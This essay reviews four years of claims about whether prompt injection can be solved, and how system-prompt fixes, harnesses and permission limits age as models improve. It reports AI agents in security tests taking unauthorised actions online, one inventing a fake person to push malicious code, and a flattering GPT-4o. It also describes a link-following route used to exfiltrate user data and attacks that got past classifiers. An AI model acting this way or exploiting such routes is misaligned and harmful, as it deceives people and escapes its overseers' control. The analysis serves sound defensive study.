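Willison has published opinions on prompt injection for four years. On 16 September 2022, in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* (Willison, 2022), he wrote that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had "no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection". A day later, in *You can’t solve AI security problems with more AI* (Willison, 2022), he called using one language model to guard another fundamentally flawed. He argued that attackers would find even a 1% gap, so people might "just have to learn to live with it". He allowed that 95% protection might be enough for some applications, and ended by saying he hoped he was wrong.

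Altman was also pessimistic about a complete fix. In May 2023, Willison recorded him saying that solving prompt injection "10/10 times" would take a whole new paradigm. Altman also expected synthetic data to be a key part of preventing it, and OpenAI later trained its Atlas browser agent on attacks that another model wrote.

In 2025 Willison still considered 95% protection "very much a failing grade" for web applications. When Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026, Willison (2026) was "unconvinced" by any protection that relies on AI. He began to give training more credit in June, after a programmer invited people to email an AI assistant and try to make it reveal a secret. None of about 6,000 attempts succeeded. Willison concluded that developers' training appeared "effective in making these attacks much harder", but still advised against using a model where a prompt injection could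 do irreversible damage.

That caution was justified. The assistant resisted thousands of emails from volunteers, but it ran on Opus 4.6, which attackers had hijacked in about 80% of the browser environments in Anthropic's tests.

In August, Anthropic announced that none of 720 attacks in an outside test had succeeded against its recent models with auto mode on. The testers had developed the attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7. Willison wrote that he "would love to believe" Anthropic had solved the problem for users of its coding agent, but wanted more independent confirmation. He had predicted that 2026 would bring a security disaster involving coding agents, comparable to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, and hoped to be proved wrong by the end of the year. Later that month he reported that a security researcher had found a way past auto mode, then corrected his report to say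 that the method wasn't a classic prompt injection.

Whether later results contradict a statement depends on its exact wording.

| Statement | What would refute it | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Willison, 2022: no known way to "reliably beat" prompt injection | A defence that always works and leaves agents useful | CaMeL guarantees some limits, but agents fail many tasks |
| Willison, 2022: adding more AI is "not the right way to go" | Learned filters that hold against adaptive attackers | Filters stop most prepared attacks, but a stronger attacker got past probes in all 40 coding scenarios |
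| Altman, 2023: a "whole new paradigm" needed for a complete fix | A conventional language model that never fails | Attacks still succeed against every leading developer's models |
| OpenAI, 2025: "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" | A complete and lasting fix | None, though success rates have fallen sharply in many tests |

Only Willison's view of learned filters now looks too strong. The filters don't meet his standard of complete confidence, but they have stopped a large share of attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The other three statements would remain true even if developers cut the attack success rate a thousandfold, so they were never much help to a team deciding whether to wait for a better model.

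Some verdicts applied only to the time when they were made. In Nolan (2025), *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas…*, the security researcher Charlie Eriksen called prompt injection a "long-term problem" and doubted that AI browsers were worth the risk for everyday users "right now". His doubt about everyday use can become outdated even if prompt injection remains a problem, so a company choosing a browser agent in late 2026 should not rely on a year-old judgment of whether the risk is worth taking.

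### The July 2026 dispute over Opus 5

The Decoder suggested that Opus 5 "may have solved" browser-based prompt injection and compared the result with OpenAI's verdict from seven months earlier. The article's claims were more cautious than its headline, and it noted that the result depended on auto mode.

Boris Cherny of Anthropic made a similar claim when he called Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet", as Willison (2026) quoted on 25 July. That was true on the Gray Swan benchmark, but Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 remained its strongest model in the browser tests without safeguards. ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes the rest of Cherny's statement, where he said the attack success rate "drops to ~0" when Anthropic combines the model with its probes and auto mode.

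On 31 July, Schneier wrote that preventing prompt injection is impossible in general. A reader calling themselves A Nonny Bunny objected that the paper Schneier cited was about jailbreaks and didn't prove this. They found it plausible that present models, which read everything as a single stream of tokens, could always be confused to some extent, but thought that other designs might avoid the problem.

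Another reader, Clive Robinson, defended the impossibility claim with an argument from communication theory. Two parties who share some information can always hide a message from a third who lacks it, so no filter can catch every hidden instruction. This is a good reason not to expect a perfect filter, especially when the filter is a weaker model than the one it protects. But an attack works only if the model obeys the hidden message, and the argument doesn't show that the model has to obey.

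Robinson added that a model's weights stay fixed for months or years, so an attack that works will keep working until the weights change. Anthropic released Opus 5 about two months after Opus 4.8, and the company can update its filters between releases. Robinson's point still applies to companies that keep using an old model without such filters.

In the September tests, a stronger automated attacker broke through Opus 5's defences in coding tasks, which gave more reason for caution. The Decoder's "may have solved" verdict on the browser still needs to be tested against attackers who can adapt to the filters.

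### Instructions that later models no longer needed

Developers can often work around smaller flaws by adding a sentence to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. This is containment because it doesn't change the model's weights, but it works only if the model follows the instruction.

The programmer Drew Breunig calls instructions added to a system prompt to correct a model's mistakes "hot fixes". Breunig (2025) compared the system prompts of Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 and found that Anthropic had removed every hot fix he had identified in the older one. These included instructions to count letters step by step and to avoid hackneyed imagery in poems. Claude 4 still gave the right number of Rs in "strawberry" without the counting instruction. Breunig infers that Anthropic had trained the new model to avoid these mistakes. That is likely, but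 "strawberry" is such a well-known test that one correct answer is weak evidence that Claude 4 can count letters in other words.

Claude 4's prompt also had a new hot fix that told the model not to start a reply by praising the user's question. Breunig links it to a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that had become notorious for flattery about a month earlier, too late for Anthropic to retrain its own model before it shipped. In that sense, the flaw was permanent for that release.

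Some fixes for model flaws didn't last. In *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, Breunig (2026) found that Anthropic had told the model to avoid the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward". Across four versions of Opus, he found that guidance about "honestly", "straightforward" and "actually" had disappeared and then returned. Training had evidently reduced the habit in one model without keeping it out of the next.

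A workaround can also create a new flaw. Fable 5's prompt strongly discouraged bullet points, and Breunig thinks this partly explains the model's cramped style, which squeezes material that should be a list into a dense paragraph. Anthropic relaxed the rule in Fable 5.1 and also replaced a long passage about how many searches to run for each kind of question with a one-sentence instruction to run only as many as needed.

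The system prompt for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, shows the same trend on a larger scale. *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025) reports that the prompt shrank from 188 lines to 169 when Sonnet 4.5 arrived. By July 2026, Anthropic had cut it by 80% for its newest models. In Willison (2026), *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, Thariq Shihipar says that the old examples had made the models less creative and that lists of prohibitions confused them when a user asked for something different.

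OpenAI gives similar advice for GPT-5.6. In a sample of its internal coding tests, shorter system prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% and cut costs by 33–67%. A team that carries old instructions over to a new model may therefore pay more for worse results.

### Scaffolding that engineers removed

A harness, often called scaffolding, is the code that turns a model into an agent by giving it tools and managing its memory. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* warns that engineers design harnesses around assumptions about what a model can't yet do, and that these assumptions "can go stale as models improve".

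Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early when it was running out of room in its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Anthropic's engineers changed the harness to clear the window during long tasks. In *A Harness Is a Hypothesis About What the Model Cannot Do Yet*, daniel-guooo writes that Opus 4.5 had a milder form of the problem and could work in one continuous session, with older material summarised automatically. With Opus 4.6, the engineers also stopped dividing long builds into "sprints". Claude Code's developers have since removed its special search tools, because the model can search files with ordinary commands.

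Accounts like these probably over-represent successes, because companies have less reason to publicise a removal that went wrong. The return of the instructions about "honestly" is one documented failure. Removals also don't work for every model. Cat Wu, who works with Shihipar, told Willison that only Anthropic's most advanced models get the shortened prompt, while older ones keep the full version. A company that sends simple jobs to a cheaper model may still need scaffolding that the best model no longer needs.

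A safeguard can also become outdated as the model it protects improves. Anthropic found that Opus 5 scored slightly worse on some measures of alignment when Opus 4.8 answered its flagged requests than when Opus 5 worked alone, because Opus 5 was better behaved. Anthropic kept the arrangement because Opus 4.8 is less capable and so can do less harm.

### The Bitter Lesson and its limits

The computer scientist Richard Sutton gave the best-known argument against hand-built structure in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that researchers repeatedly build their own understanding of a problem into their systems, which helps at first, but that progress then levels off and general methods that use growing computing power, such as search and learning, overtake these systems. In chess, programs that relied on massive search beat those built around human understanding of the game. Sutton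 described the same pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

If Sutton's argument holds for agents, engineers who spend months working around a model's weakness will probably see a later model make that work unnecessary. The context resets and sprints fit this well. In *Agent Harness Engineering*, however, Osmani argues that a decent model with a great harness beats a great model with a bad one. Both can be right, because Osmani is comparing systems that exist today and Sutton was describing what happens over years. A team that needs a working product this quarter may sensibly build scaffolding that it expects to throw away.

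Permission limits, unlike context resets, remain useful when the model improves. A context reset makes up for a missing ability by helping an agent finish a job it would otherwise abandon, so a better model doesn't need it. A spending cap limits the company's loss if the agent makes a mistake or an attacker hijacks it, which can still happen with a better model.

Limits can become more valuable as models become more capable. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute ran cybersecurity tests on agents that had internet access and no misuse classifiers. Willison reports that the institute found 19 instances of agents taking unauthorised action on the live internet. In the most serious one, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code accepted into a real software project and invented a second person to vouch for it. A weaker model would probably not have managed such an elaborate deception, but blocking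 network access would have stopped either model.

Some measures both make up for a model's limited ability and guard against security risks, so teams have to consider the two purposes separately. Wu recalls reading every permission request closely when Claude Code was new, and often refusing because the agent hadn't checked the right file. Better models have largely removed that reason for the requests. But the requests were also meant to stop dangerous commands, and a more competent agent can still be tricked into running one. CaMeL's fixed plan similarly protects against hijacking but limits what a capable model can do.

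### The costs of keeping a workaround

A workaround continues to use resources after it is built. Anthropic now maintains different Claude Code prompts for different models, and a designated owner has to approve changes to them. System prompts also take up part of the context window. Breunig estimated that Claude 4's system prompt was about 23,000 tokens, more than 11% of the window.

Deterministic limits need maintenance as well. Anthropic had restricted which web addresses Claude could open, so that a hidden instruction couldn't make it send private data out in an address. But it also let Claude follow links on pages it had already opened. In July 2026, Willison described how a researcher had used those links to extract a user's name, home city and employer. The code had worked as written, but its designers had overlooked this route. Anthropic closed it by no longer letting Claude follow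 those links.

Users can weaken limits too. By June 2026, 49.5% of Claude Code's active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without approval, according to Anthropic. Most of these rules were so broad that they allowed almost any command, and the share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A company that reviewed its permissions only at launch might have much less protection than it thought.

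Willison warned in 2022 that upgrading a model meant starting again on its defences, because the new one might read the same prompt differently. Changing a filter can also make earlier test results out of date. After Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, attacked auto mode, Anthropic strengthened the classifier. In a new test, it caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. A team that retested only the known failures would not have found the new ones.

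Workarounds also make it hard to tell whether a flaw is still there. If the prompt tells a model to count letters step by step and it counts correctly, the team can't tell whether the instruction is still needed. It has to run the model without the instruction, on enough tasks to notice a rare failure. Showing that a flaw occurs in fewer than 1% of tasks takes about 300 tasks without a failure. With ten workarounds, removing one at a time would take about 3,000 runs for every new model. Even then, two workarounds may each look unnecessary only because the other is still in place. Testing every combination would reveal this, but it would take more than 300,000 runs.

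For security filters, the team should run such tests away from real users and real data. The results can change which measures it is willing to switch off. For example, a team that saw only Opus 4.8's near-perfect browser results with filters on might have thought the model itself was safe and turned the filters off.
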